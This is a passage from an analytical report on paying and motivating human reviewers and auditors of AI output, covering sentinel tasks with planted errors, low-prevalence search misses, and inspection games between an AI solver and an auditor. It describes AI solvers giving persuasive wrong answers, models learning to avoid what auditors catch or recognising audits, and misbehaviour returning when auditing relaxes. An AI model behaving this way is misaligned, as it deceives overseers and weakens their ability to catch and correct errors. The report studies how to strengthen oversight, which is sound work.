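With these numbers, a principal can also prefer a worse AI. Suppose a missed error costs it $1,000. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, $10 per correct item buys full effort, so no errors get through and the total cost is $10 per item. With an AI that is wrong 3% of the time, the principal would have to pay $33.33 per item for full effort, while unchecked errors cost it $30, so it stops paying for checks. The error rate has to fall to 1% before the cost of unchecked errors returns to $10 per item. Full effort costs the reviewer only 50 cents an item, so checking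 would be worthwhile at all of these error rates if the principal could buy the effort directly.

### Whether a cleverer pay rule helps

Pay needn't be proportional to accuracy, so Yin and colleagues consider any rule that bases pay on which of a reviewer's answers are right, as long as another right answer never reduces it. This covers bonuses for reaching a threshold and, they say, bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers. They conclude that expected pay must still be at least μ⁻¹(*C* · log(1/*p*)), where μ describes how much the reviewer values money. For a risk-neutral reviewer, this minimum is *C* · log(1/*p*), which has no upper limit but grows slowly, since each tenfold fall in the error rate adds the same amount.

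The proof requires a single pay rule to sustain the effort at every possible error rate. A principal that knows the error rate can pay much less by designing the rule around it. At an error rate of 1%, it could pay about $82 for a batch of 100 items if every answer is right, and nothing otherwise. The reviewer then does best by catching half the errors, which gives her a 61% chance of being paid. Expected pay is about 50 cents per item, a hundredth of what the linear rule costs. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, using a batch of 1,000 items keeps the cost per item about the same. If the batch size is fixed, pay still grows in proportion to 1/*p*.

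So accuracy pay can still work in theory, but the batch bonus would be hard to use. The principal has to find out the truth about all 100 items. A reviewer who works as hard as the principal wants still misses the bonus 39% of the time, and one who realises halfway through that she has made a mistake has no reason to continue.

The collapse also depends on the assumption that pay can't be negative. If the principal could fine the reviewer $50 for each wrong answer, it could pay her a base of 37.5 cents per item and get the same effort as with the $50 bonus. She would expect to lose 25 cents per item to fines, and the remaining 12.5 cents would just cover her effort. Few people would accept a fine 133 times their fee, but the threat of losing a well-paid contract works much the same way.

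According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon favour an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, which changes what the reviewer has to check. Suppose the AI is still wrong on 1% of items overall, but all its errors fall in a tenth of the items, which the reviewer can identify in advance. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so paying $5 per correct item is enough there, and the principal pays nothing for the rest. The principal's expected cost falls from $49.75 to about 48 cents per item. However, Knowledge at Wharton also describes modern AI tools as failing rarely but unpredictably, and that kind of AI offers no such saving.

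Cachon also suggests making inspection quicker or easier, perhaps with AI tools that help people audit AI output. In the example, halving the effort of inspection halves the required pay. This offsets a halving of the error rate, but if errors become ten times rarer, inspection has to take a tenth of the effort to keep pay the same.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Yin and colleagues' own remedy is the *sentinel task*, an item with a known answer on which the AI's output is deliberately wrong. The principal turns each item into a sentinel with probability ρ and pays a bonus *b* if the reviewer corrects it. She earns nothing extra on ordinary items, but she can't tell which items are which, so she has to decide how hard to look before she knows. A risk-neutral reviewer adds effort until:

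ρ · *b* · *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

The condition no longer depends on the AI's error rate. If 5% of items are sentinels, the reviewer who should catch half the errors needs a bonus of 0.5/0.05 = $10. She corrects half the sentinels, so the principal pays an expected 0.05 × 0.5 × $10 = 25 cents per item, whether the AI is wrong on one item in a hundred or one in a million. The reviewer whose checks cost 20 cents each would need a bonus of $4.

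A reviewer who copies the AI will fail every sentinel but pass most of the golden questions that annotation firms already use. The AI answers golden questions as it would any others, so if its error rate is 1%, the reviewer gets 99% of them right by copying.

Only the product of ρ and *b* affects a risk-neutral reviewer's effort, so the principal could equally plant errors in 1% of items and pay $50 for each. Using fewer sentinels wastes less of her time but makes her earnings depend more on luck, which matters if she dislikes risk. Yin and colleagues derive the best sentinel rate for a principal who wants to estimate an average from the labels. With base pay of $1 per item, a $10 bonus and sentinels that cost almost nothing to make, the best rate is about 9%.

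Sentinels keep the reviewer working at a fixed cost, but they can't make her work more valuable. At an error rate of 0.1%, the principal in the 5% example pays about $526 in bonuses for each real error the reviewer catches. If a missed error costs less than that, the principal should let the AI work unchecked.

### How to make a sentinel, and what happens if reviewers recognise it

The principal can make a sentinel by altering a correct AI answer, for example by moving a bounding box in an image or changing a fact in a text. This is easy to do on a large scale, but the planted errors may not resemble the AI's own. The principal can also reuse old items on which the AI made a mistake that a person later corrected. These errors are real, but the supply is limited. They also include only mistakes that somebody noticed, so the AI's most subtle errors are probably missing.

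If reviewers can sometimes recognise a sentinel, their effort on an ordinary item depends on how likely they think it is to be one. Suppose something about the ordinary items makes a reviewer put that probability at 2% instead of 5%. With a $10 bonus, her effort on them falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and she catches a fifth of the real errors. If she can always tell the two apart, she makes no effort on ordinary items. Her record on sentinels might look excellent in both cases, so the principal could easily believe that the scheme was working.

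Yin and colleagues argue that recognition of sentinels is less of a problem when errors are hard to find but easy to fix, as in proofreading. If reviewers can identify a sentinel only by reading the text properly, they have already done the work the principal wanted. This seems right as long as finding the planted errors takes the same kind of reading as finding the real ones. In Beck and colleagues' emissions study, workers caught most wrong digits but missed most errors of definition, so paying reviewers to find altered digits would encourage them to check digits rather than definitions.

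Yin and colleagues tested their method on simulated annotators, so their experiments don't show whether people respond to sentinels as the theory predicts. The researchers took real data, including a Pew survey on political messages after the 2020 US election, and generated labels from annotators who followed the model's equations. For the same precision, the method cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey data and about 70% less on data about proteins. It still did better when the simulated annotators responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as the principal expected, and when they underestimated the chance of a sentinel by a fifth. The method therefore tolerates some errors in its model of the reviewer.

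### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua did test people, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He starts from a model in which a recruiter can either investigate a candidate, at a cost *C*, and be certain of making the right decision, or rely on the AI's signal. If a right decision is worth 1 and *C* is 0.1, she investigates only if she is less than 90% sure after seeing the signal. She makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because she investigates every candidate, or with a perfect AI, because its signal is always right. With an AI between these extremes, she accepts some wrong answers. A more accurate AI can therefore make the final decisions less accurate, because she investigates fewer candidates.

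Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform to review 44 résumés each for a software job. They decided whether each candidate's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters charged an average of $40.25 for the hour, and each could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

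He randomly assigned each recruiter to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 résumés were for practice, with feedback after each decision. The results below cover the other 32 résumés and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figure for each AI group is the average of the group without AI plus the adjusted difference between the two groups.

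| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI recommendations followed | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct interview decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs were less accurate than those with the worse one. The evidence for this is weak. On the interview decisions, the two groups' accuracy differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The difference is clearer on the 10-point scale, which also gives credit for being confident when right, but it is still borderline (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

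The difference in time is much larger and very unlikely to be due to chance, but it isn't clear that the better AI made recruiters less attentive. Those with the 85% AI spent about as long on each résumé as those with no AI, although Dell'Acqua's model implies that people without useful advice should work hardest. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer per résumé, perhaps because they were working out whether to believe it. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of a résumé, hardly differed between groups.

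The figures for recruiters with the 75% AI are also hard to reconcile. If they followed only 53% of its recommendations and were still right 75.4% of the time, they must have overruled about 95% of its errors. That would be remarkable for people who were right 72% of the time on their own. The measure of following may capture something other than simple agreement, or one of the figures may be wrong.

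Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. Recruiters with the 85% AI were right 74% of the time, so the firm would have done better to use the AI alone. He also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage. The company was "very pleased" with one and "pleased" with the other, so it is impossible to tell which words people responded to. He is more optimistic that the results for time and effort would replicate.

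The experiment is some evidence that people look harder when they expect more errors. It provides little evidence about incentive collapse, because an AI that is wrong 15% of the time is wrong too often to test it.

### Missing rare targets

Psychologists have studied much rarer events in visual search experiments, in which people look for a target that appears in only some of the images, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold as the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* says that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets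 when they appear 10% of the time or less. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners too.

Incentive collapse could produce the same pattern, since a careful search is less likely to find anything when targets are rarer. One other explanation is that after many images with nothing in them, people may get used to answering "no" and do so before they have finished looking. Rich, Kunar and colleagues (2008), in *Why do we miss rare targets?*, suggest that the effect could help reveal the rules people use to end a search. Haste can't be the only cause, though, because Wolfe and colleagues later forced people to respond more slowly and it didn't help. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects the early-quitting explanation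 altogether.

Reviewers' attention may also drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and measured how often their minds wandered. The researchers attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. People whose minds wander may fully intend to search and have good reason to, so it isn't clear that money would keep them focused.

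A third possibility is that people see the target but demand more evidence before they report it. Psychologists call this a shift in *criterion*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pools studies of how feedback affects it. Such a shift can be rational. Suppose a reviewer notices an odd phrase that appears in 80% of the AI's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that this answer is wrong is 64%. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the chance is only 14%, and she may reasonably let the answer pass even though she has looked just as carefully.

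Payoffs affect what people find. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, varied how often a target appeared in a cluttered scene and what people gained or lost by detecting or missing it. People detected rarer targets less often, but their choices maximised their expected reward once the researchers allowed for people perceiving rewards non-linearly. The conclusion depends on that adjustment, because earlier studies without it had found that people responded to rewards less than optimally. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. When reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

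Airports already use something like sentinel tasks. Their software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and screeners have to spot them. Laboratory evidence on seeding targets is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including having people search in pairs and adding a more common kind of target. Only inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback worked, and it also made people report more targets that weren't there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did no better than having two people read each image. A second reader may be the simpler choice if the principal can afford one.

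It is unclear how far this carries over to AI review. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic studies of vigilance used signals that soon disappeared, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. An AI's answer also stays on the screen, so in that respect reviewing it is closer to reading a mammogram than to a classic vigilance task. But checking a legal argument or a piece of code takes reasoning as well as looking, so there is little reason to expect the same miss rates.

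### Telling lost motivation from lost attention

A reviewer who skips checks because they don't pay needs a better reason to check. One whose mind wanders already has a reason but needs the task to hold her attention. One who notices a problem but isn't sure it's real may need to hear that missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm. Sentinels might help all three, since they tie pay to checking and make errors more common. But a 5% sentinel rate raises the share of wrong answers from 1% to only about 6%, still in the range where untrained searchers miss at least 40% of targets. A rate high enough to motivate the reviewer in theory may therefore still leave much of the attention problem.

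The theory suggests how to find out which problem a principal has. A risk-neutral reviewer should work equally hard for a $10 bonus on 5% of items and a $2 bonus on 25% of them. If she catches a larger share of sentinels at the higher rate, their rarity was probably part of the problem, although a dislike of irregular pay could have the same effect. The principal can also keep the rate at 5% and raise the bonus from $10 to $15, which in the worked example should raise the reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 75%. If her catch rate doesn't change, a lack of motivation is probably not the problem.

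Routine records are much less informative about a reviewer's performance than tests with planted harmful actions. Suppose a reviewer has to approve each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a file or sending an email, and 1% of the proposed actions are harmful. She approves 100% of them if she reads nothing, 99.5% if she catches half the harmful ones, and 99% if she never makes a mistake. Her approval rate is therefore very high whether she oversees the agent perfectly or not at all. The share of planted harmful actions she stops would distinguish the two cases, provided that the system blocks those actions even when she approves them.

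## Choosing what to inspect when the other side reacts

People and AIs may change their behavior in response to inspection. Drivers slow down where they expect speed cameras, and an AI that a developer trains on audit results may learn to avoid whatever the auditors catch. Game theorists model such situations with the *inspection game*, in which one side chooses whether to comply and the other chooses whether to pay for an inspection. In the standard model, a harsher penalty for misconduct leads to fewer inspections and leaves the amount of misconduct unchanged. In experiments with people, harsher penalties reduced both inspections and misconduct.

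### A solver and an auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to two AI models, a *solver* that answers prompts and an *auditor* that decides whether to send an answer for a closer check. It builds on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument that people break rules when the expected gain exceeds the expected punishment, and adds that the auditor needs a reason to act too. The algebra is the same if the auditor is a person.

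The solver complies with probability *x*. Otherwise it misbehaves, for instance by giving a persuasive answer that is wrong. The auditor audits with probability *y*, and in the simplest version an audit always reveals the truth. The outcome depends on five payoffs, with illustrative values:

- *R*, the auditor's reward for catching misconduct: 1
- *k*, the cost of any audit: 0.2
- *f*, the extra cost of a false alarm, when she audits an answer that turns out to be compliant: 0.3
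- *g*, the solver's gain from misconduct: 1
- *D*, the penalty margin, meaning the difference between what the solver gets for a compliant answer and what it gets when she catches it misbehaving: 4

The auditor earns nothing if she doesn't audit. If she does, she earns on average:

(1 − *x*) · *R* − *x* · *f* − *k*

She always audits if this is positive and never does if it is negative. She is willing to audit some answers and not others only if it is exactly zero, which requires:

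*x** = (*R* − *k*)/(*R* + *f*) = 0.8/1.3 = 0.615

The solver gains *g* by misbehaving but loses *D* if the auditor checks. Complying is therefore better by *y* · *D* − *g*, and the solver is indifferent when:

*y** = *g*/*D* = 1/4 = 0.25

In the game's only equilibrium, the solver complies with probability 61.5% and the auditor audits with probability 25%. This is a *mixed equilibrium*, meaning that players choose between actions with fixed probabilities. If the solver always complied, auditing would only cost the auditor money, so she would stop. The solver would then start to misbehave, she would go back to auditing, and the solver would go back to complying.

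### The paradox of penalties

In equilibrium, how often the solver complies depends only on the auditor's reward and costs, and how often the auditor checks depends only on the solver's gain and penalty.

If the principal doubles the penalty margin from 4 to 8, the solver at first does better to comply every time, because a 25% chance of losing 8 outweighs a certain gain of 1. The auditor then finds nothing, so she can cut back to auditing 12.5% of answers, where the solver is again indifferent between complying and misbehaving. Compliance returns to its original 61.5%. The share of all answers that contain uncaught misconduct rises from 28.8% to 33.7%, because the solver misbehaves as often as before and the auditor checks half as often.

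Doubling the auditor's reward for a catch from 1 to 2 works better. The solver's compliance rises to 1.8/2.3, or 78.3%, while auditing stays at 25%, even though the principal wanted the auditor to check more.

The argument attracted social scientists because it could explain a puzzle in criminology. Becker's model implies that harsher sentences reduce crime, but field studies have found no consistent effect. If police and prosecutors respond to harsher sentences by looking less hard, the effects of the two changes on crime could cancel out.

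That takes a lot of strategic reasoning. Each side has to base its behaviour on the other side's payoffs and ignore changes in its own. It also has to choose exactly the right frequency, even though it loses nothing by choosing another.

### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested the paradox on 196 people, half of them potential thieves and half inspectors. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, give the details. The participants first earned money in a quiz. In each of 30 rounds, the computer then randomly grouped two potential thieves with two inspectors. Each potential thief could take money from the other, gaining 5 points and costing the victim 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to check whether one of the potential thieves had stolen, and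 earned 10 points if they had. A caught thief lost 6 points under the low penalty and 25 under the high one.

In this game, inspecting an honest person costs no more than any other inspection, so *f* is zero. In equilibrium, people steal with probability 5/10 (50%), whatever the penalty. Inspectors check with probability 5/6 (83%) under the low penalty and 5/25 (20%) under the high one.

About half the participants had the low penalty for 15 rounds and then the high one, and the others had the reverse order. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the 15 round averages.

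| | Theft in equilibrium | Observed theft | Inspection in equilibrium | Observed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty, rounds 1–15 | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| High penalty, rounds 16–30 | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| High penalty, rounds 1–15 | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| Low penalty, rounds 16–30 | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

*Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game* (Rauhut, 2006), a set of slides with preliminary results, reports that the high penalty reduced inspection by 15 percentage points, much less than the 63 predicted by the equilibrium. The high penalty also reduced theft by 21 points, though the equilibrium predicts no change.

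Many participants weren't choosing their best option, given what the others were doing. In the rounds where the high penalty came second, inspectors checked about 35% of the time. At that rate, each theft lost the thief an average of 3.75 points, yet people still stole in about four rounds out of ten. Inspectors lost less money by their mistakes. When 60% of people stole under the low penalty, an inspection earned an average of 1 point. The slides give an exchange rate of 2 euro cents per point for inspectors and 10 cents for potential thieves, so an inspector who didn't check gave up about 2 cents.

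People might have got closer to the equilibrium with more practice. Rauhut compared their choices with *fictitious play*, a model in which each player responds to how often opponents have chosen each action so far, and concluded that people learn only slowly in this situation. The order of the penalties also seems to have mattered. Theft and inspection were more common under both penalties among people who started with the high penalty, which the equilibrium doesn't predict.

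### Paying the inspector more

*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested the other half of the theory, that a larger reward for inspectors reduces crime without making them inspect more. Two hundred people played a similar game of theft and inspection. Larger rewards reduced theft, as predicted, but inspectors also inspected more.

Rauhut distinguishes the *strategic incentive effect*, in which a person's incentives change only the opponent's behaviour, from the *own incentive effect*, in which they also change the person's own behaviour. Game theorists usually call the second the *own-payoff effect*, meaning that people respond to changes in their own payoffs when a mixed equilibrium predicts they won't. Thieves responded this way to a higher penalty in the earlier experiment, and inspectors responded this way to a higher reward in this one.

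The two experiments lead to fairly similar advice for a principal. Higher rewards for catching misconduct reduced it both in theory and in the laboratory. Higher penalties reduced it only in the laboratory, so a principal who relies on them is relying on people not being very strategic. The slides had already concluded that strong incentives for inspectors were the efficient policy.

### Fines and bonuses

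*Encouraging compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compares fines for people an authority catches breaking a rule with bonuses for people it finds complying. Both make compliance more attractive, but standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them.

This happens because fines and bonuses change the inspector's own incentives, if she keeps the fines and pays the bonuses herself. In the solver–auditor example, a fine of 1 raises her reward for a catch from 1 to 2, so equilibrium compliance rises to 78.3%. A bonus of 1 instead raises her extra cost of auditing a compliant answer from 0.3 to 1.3. Compliance then falls to 0.8/2.3, or 34.8%, because the solver has to misbehave more often before she finds an audit worthwhile. In both cases, the solver has one more unit at stake in an audit, so auditing falls to 1/5, or 20%.

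Fines did deter violations in the experiment. Bonuses had a much weaker effect on compliance than the theory predicts, which is what an own-payoff effect would produce. A bonus gives the inspector a reason to look less, but it also gives the other side a direct reason to comply, and the two partly offset each other. (Rewards that an inspector can choose to give or withhold raise questions of fairness, which a later section takes up.)

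An audit team that has to justify every clean audit to its manager, or loses part of its budget when an audit finds nothing, has the same reason to audit less as an inspector who pays bonuses for good conduct. The principal could reward good conduct from a separate budget, so that the rewards don't discourage auditing.

### Quantal response

*Quantal response* models, in which people make random errors more often when little is at stake, can explain the own-payoff effect. In the most common version, logit quantal response, the probability of choosing action *a* is:

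P(*a*) = exp(λ · EU(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ · EU(*b*))

EU(*a*) is the expected utility of action *a*, the sum runs over all available actions *b*, and λ measures how strongly the person responds to differences in payoff. If there are only two options and one is better by Δ, this simplifies to:

P(better option) = 1/(1 + exp(−λ · Δ))

When λ is zero, people choose at random. As λ grows, they come closer to always choosing the best option. With λ at 1, someone picks the better option 73% of the time if it is better by 1, but only 52% of the time if it is better by 0.1.

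In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each side responds to the other in this way, and each side's choices match what the other is responding to. For the solver and the auditor, this means:

*x* = 1/(1 + exp(−λ · (*y* · *D* − *g*)))

*y* = 1/(1 + exp(−λ · (*R* − *k* − *x* · (*R* + *f*))))

The expressions multiplied by λ had to equal zero in the mixed equilibrium. Here they can take other values, so a change in a player's own payoffs directly changes how often that player takes each action. The table compares the two predictions, with λ set to 1 for both sides.

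| | Compliance, mixed equilibrium | Auditing, mixed equilibrium | Compliance, quantal response | Auditing, quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 61.5% | 25.0% | 70.7% | 47.0% |
| Penalty margin doubled | 61.5% | 12.5% | 90.5% | 40.7% |
| Catch reward doubled | 78.3% | 25.0% | 74.7% | 52.1% |
| Fine of 1, kept by the auditor | 78.3% | 20.0% | 80.7% | 48.6% |
| Bonus of 1, paid by the auditor | 34.8% | 20.0% | 65.7% | 33.0% |

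The quantal response figures match the direction of the experimental results. A harsher penalty raises compliance and slightly reduces auditing. A higher catch reward raises both. The bonus still lowers compliance, but by 5 points instead of 27.

The model predicts exact rates less well. If λ is 0.2 per point for everyone in Rauhut's penalty experiment, the formula gives 59% theft and 54% inspection under the low penalty, which is close to what people did. Under the high penalty it gives 39% inspection, which is also plausible, but only 28% theft, and participants stole considerably more than that. A single λ for both roles and both penalties seems too simple, perhaps because inspectors had less money at stake.

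Rauhut and Junker tested a related explanation in computer simulations. Their simulated thieves and inspectors learned from experience how often the other side stole or inspected. Random noise distorted either the players' estimates of what the other side would do (the *bounded learning* model) or the whole decision (the *bounded decision-making* model). Without noise, both models reproduced the mixed equilibrium on average. With about half the weight on noise, the bounded decision-making model produced rates much like those in the experiment, but the bounded learning model didn't fit with any amount of noise.

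If this is right, telling inspectors exactly how often people steal wouldn't be enough to make them choose well. But the evidence is limited. The researchers acknowledge that the results depend on the type of noise, and they judged the fit by comparing ranges. The payoffs also make the test less informative, because the theft rate in the mixed equilibrium is 50%, the same rate that random choice would produce. A study with a theft equilibrium of 20% or 80% could separate these explanations much better.

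Own-payoff effects make the paradox of penalties less worrying, but to rely on them, a principal has to know how large they are. A later section uses quantal response to set safety margins for this.

### When the auditor commits in advance

In the standard game, both sides choose at the same time. The result changes if the principal announces an audit rule in advance and can hold the auditor to it. If the rule is to check 25% of answers, a solver that complies when indifferent will always comply. Doubling the penalty margin then lets the principal halve the audit rate to 12.5% and still get full compliance. The paradox of penalties therefore applies when auditors decide for themselves how much to check, but not when someone else sets the rate and enforces it.

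If the auditor herself announces the audit rate, paying her more can increase violations. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* (Andreozzi, 2004) shows that stronger incentives to enforce the law have this effect when the inspector moves first. In the example, this can happen if each violation also lowers the auditor's payoff by 0.4, because she cares about the harm or has to deal with complaints. If she commits to auditing 25% of answers, the solver complies and auditing lowers her payoff by an average of 0.125 per answer. If she commits to slightly less than 25%, the solver always misbehaves. She then earns about 0.2 per answer from catches but loses 0.4 from the violations, so she prefers to deter them. Doubling the catch reward raises her earnings from catches to about 0.45, and she then does better by letting the solver misbehave.

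A principal who judges auditors by their catches may not notice when they aren't looking, because few catches could also mean that nobody misbehaves. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) models a principal who can't observe misconduct directly and finds that harsher punishment can then weaken deterrence, because it lowers the maximum amount of monitoring that the principal can induce. Higher rewards for detection can also lead to less monitoring and more misconduct if the monitor is strongly motivated to curb misconduct for its own sake. A bonus per catch may therefore be a poor way to pay auditors who already care about safety.

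Real audits can also be wrong. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) considers people deciding whether to punish when the evidence is unclear. Higher fines may make them less willing to punish, which can undo some of the intended deterrence. Similarly, an auditor who is only 60% sure that something is wrong might hesitate to flag an AI agent if one flag stops a large project.

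### When the inspected party is an AI

In the laboratory experiments, people inspected other people. Human auditors of AI systems would still have their own payoffs and probably respond to them, but the player they inspect would not be a person.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues studied language models rather than people. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a fairly small model for writing code, as both solver and auditor. The solver either wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor saw the program and either wrote a test meant to make it fail or abstained. A separate algorithm repeatedly chose one of eight reward schedules for the two models, favouring those that had recently led to better results.

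With this method, the share of all samples in which the solver submitted incorrect code fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It stayed at about 60% when the researchers kept the rewards fixed or trained the solver alone. On a separate set of 400 programming tasks, the share was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% for the model trained under a simple fixed reward. But the solver abstained so often on these tasks that its overall score, by the researchers' own measure, was lower than the untrained model's. Each version had only one training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The experiment supports changing rewards during training, but it provides little evidence about whether equilibrium predictions hold and none about how a human auditor would behave.

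In this usage, an AI has an "incentive" to do something if training makes it more likely to do it, whether or not it thinks about rewards. The gain from misconduct, *g*, can come from ordinary training, for example when human raters prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest "I don't know". A penalty works only if audit results are used in training. If an auditor catches and corrects an error but nobody uses her finding in training, the solver loses nothing and *D* is zero.

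An AI might also not react at all during a session. If its weights stay fixed and its behaviour doesn't depend on how closely people are watching, its rate of misconduct is constant, and the auditor faces the simpler choice from the previous section. With the original payoffs, an audit is worthwhile only if at least 38.5% of answers involve misconduct. An agent that can see earlier flags in its working context, or that has learned to recognise audits, might react during the session.

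Otherwise the reaction comes with the next version of the model, which could produce a cycle. Auditors find little wrong with one version and relax, the developer trains the next version under weak auditing, and that version learns to misbehave. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues note that the mixed equilibrium is generally not stable when models learn gradually, so training need not settle there. In Rauhut and Junker's simulations, players with no noise in their decisions swung widely around the equilibrium, but a little noise quickly damped the swings. A fixed audit rate would break the cycle, but auditors would still need a reason to look carefully, and planted errors could give them one.

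The auditor may not know the solver's payoffs either. In the game she needs *g* and *D* to work out the right audit rate, but nobody can look up how much an AI "gains" from a persuasive wrong answer. If she thinks the gain is 0.5 when it is 1, she will audit 12.5% of answers instead of 25%, and a solver that takes any advantage will always misbehave. If she thinks it is 2, she will audit 50%, which wastes effort but keeps the solver honest. When the gain is uncertain and misconduct would do serious harm, it makes sense to audit more than the best estimate implies.

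The own-payoff effect can persist when only the auditor is human, so the paradox of penalties can disappear even if the AI is perfectly strategic. Suppose the solver exploits any advantage perfectly, while the auditor follows the logit rule with λ at 5, so that she picks an option that is better by 0.2 about 73% of the time. The solver is still indifferent between complying and not complying only when she audits 25% of answers. For her to audit that often, the solver has to comply 78.4% of the time, compared with 61.5% if she made no mistakes. Doubling the penalty margin halves auditing to 12.5%, as in the standard game, but raises compliance to 91.5%. This is because she audits less often only when skipping an audit is more clearly the better choice, which requires misconduct to be rarer. The figures depend heavily on λ, which nobody appears to have measured for people auditing AI systems.

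## Risk aversion and reported confidence

A risk-neutral reviewer values a 5% chance of a $10 bonus at 50 cents. Many people would rather have a slightly smaller sum for certain. This *risk aversion* makes rare bonuses less effective, and it can lead overseers to report less confidence than they have. Economists have devised a way to pay people for stated probabilities that should encourage truthful reports whatever their attitude to risk. But in an experiment, people reported less truthfully when they could see in detail how the payment was calculated.

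### Rare bonuses cost more

Economists describe risk aversion with a *concave* utility function, in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of the dollar amount, $25 is worth 5 units and $100 is worth 10. A coin toss for $100 or nothing is then worth 5 units on average, so a reviewer with this utility function would accept $25 instead, even though the toss pays $50 on average.

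Yin and colleagues allow for this in their model of sentinel tasks, the planted errors that reviewers earn a bonus for finding. The utility of the bonus simply replaces its dollar value. Suppose again that the reviewer's chance of catching an error equals her effort *e*, which costs her *e*²/2. If a share ρ of items are sentinels and the bonus is *b*, she works until:

ρ · √*b* = *e*

To get an effort of 0.5 from a risk-averse reviewer, the principal has to pay a bonus *b* of (0.5/ρ)². A risk-neutral reviewer needs a bonus of only 0.5/ρ. Either reviewer catches half the sentinels, so the expected cost per item is ρ · 0.5 · *b*.

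| | Bonus, risk-neutral | Cost per item, risk-neutral | Bonus, square-root utility | Cost per item, square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% sentinels | $10 | $0.25 | $100 | $2.50 |
| 20% sentinels | $2.50 | $0.25 | $6.25 | $0.625 |

The risk-neutral reviewer costs the same at either rate, but the risk-averse one costs four times as much when sentinels are a quarter as common. (The gap between the two reviewers at a given rate means less, because it depends on the units in which effort is measured against money.)

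Risk aversion changes how many sentinels a principal should use. Suppose each sentinel costs $5 to prepare and review. If the reviewer is risk-neutral, the principal should plant as few as possible and pay a lot for each. If the reviewer has square-root utility, the total cost per item is 0.125/ρ + 5ρ dollars, which is lowest when ρ, the share of items that are sentinels, is about 16%.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer considers each item's bonus separately. If she considers her monthly income instead, the effect nearly disappears. Suppose she reviews 1,000 items a month for $1 each, 5% of them are sentinels, and she catches half of the sentinels, earning a $10 bonus for each. Her monthly income averages $1,250, with a standard deviation of about $49. With square-root utility for the monthly total, she would give up only about 50 cents a month to make her income certain. Sonnemans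 and Offerman (2001), in *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, note that luck should average out over repeated tasks, but cite experimental evidence that people may not behave as if it does. Risk aversion probably matters most for an auditor who finds one serious problem a year, since she has too few finds for luck to average out.

### Paying for honest probabilities

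Some protocols ask overseers how confident they are as well as what they think. The usual way to pay for such a report is the *quadratic scoring rule*. Suppose a reviewer believes that an AI's answer is right with probability *p* and reports the probability *r*. She earns 1 − (1 − *r*)² dollars if the answer turns out to be right and 1 − *r*² if it turns out to be wrong. Her expected pay is:

*p* · [1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *r*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²

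Her report affects only the last term, which is zero if she reports her true belief and lowers her pay otherwise. The rule is therefore a *proper scoring rule*, a way of paying for a stated probability under which a risk-neutral person maximises her expected pay by stating her true belief.

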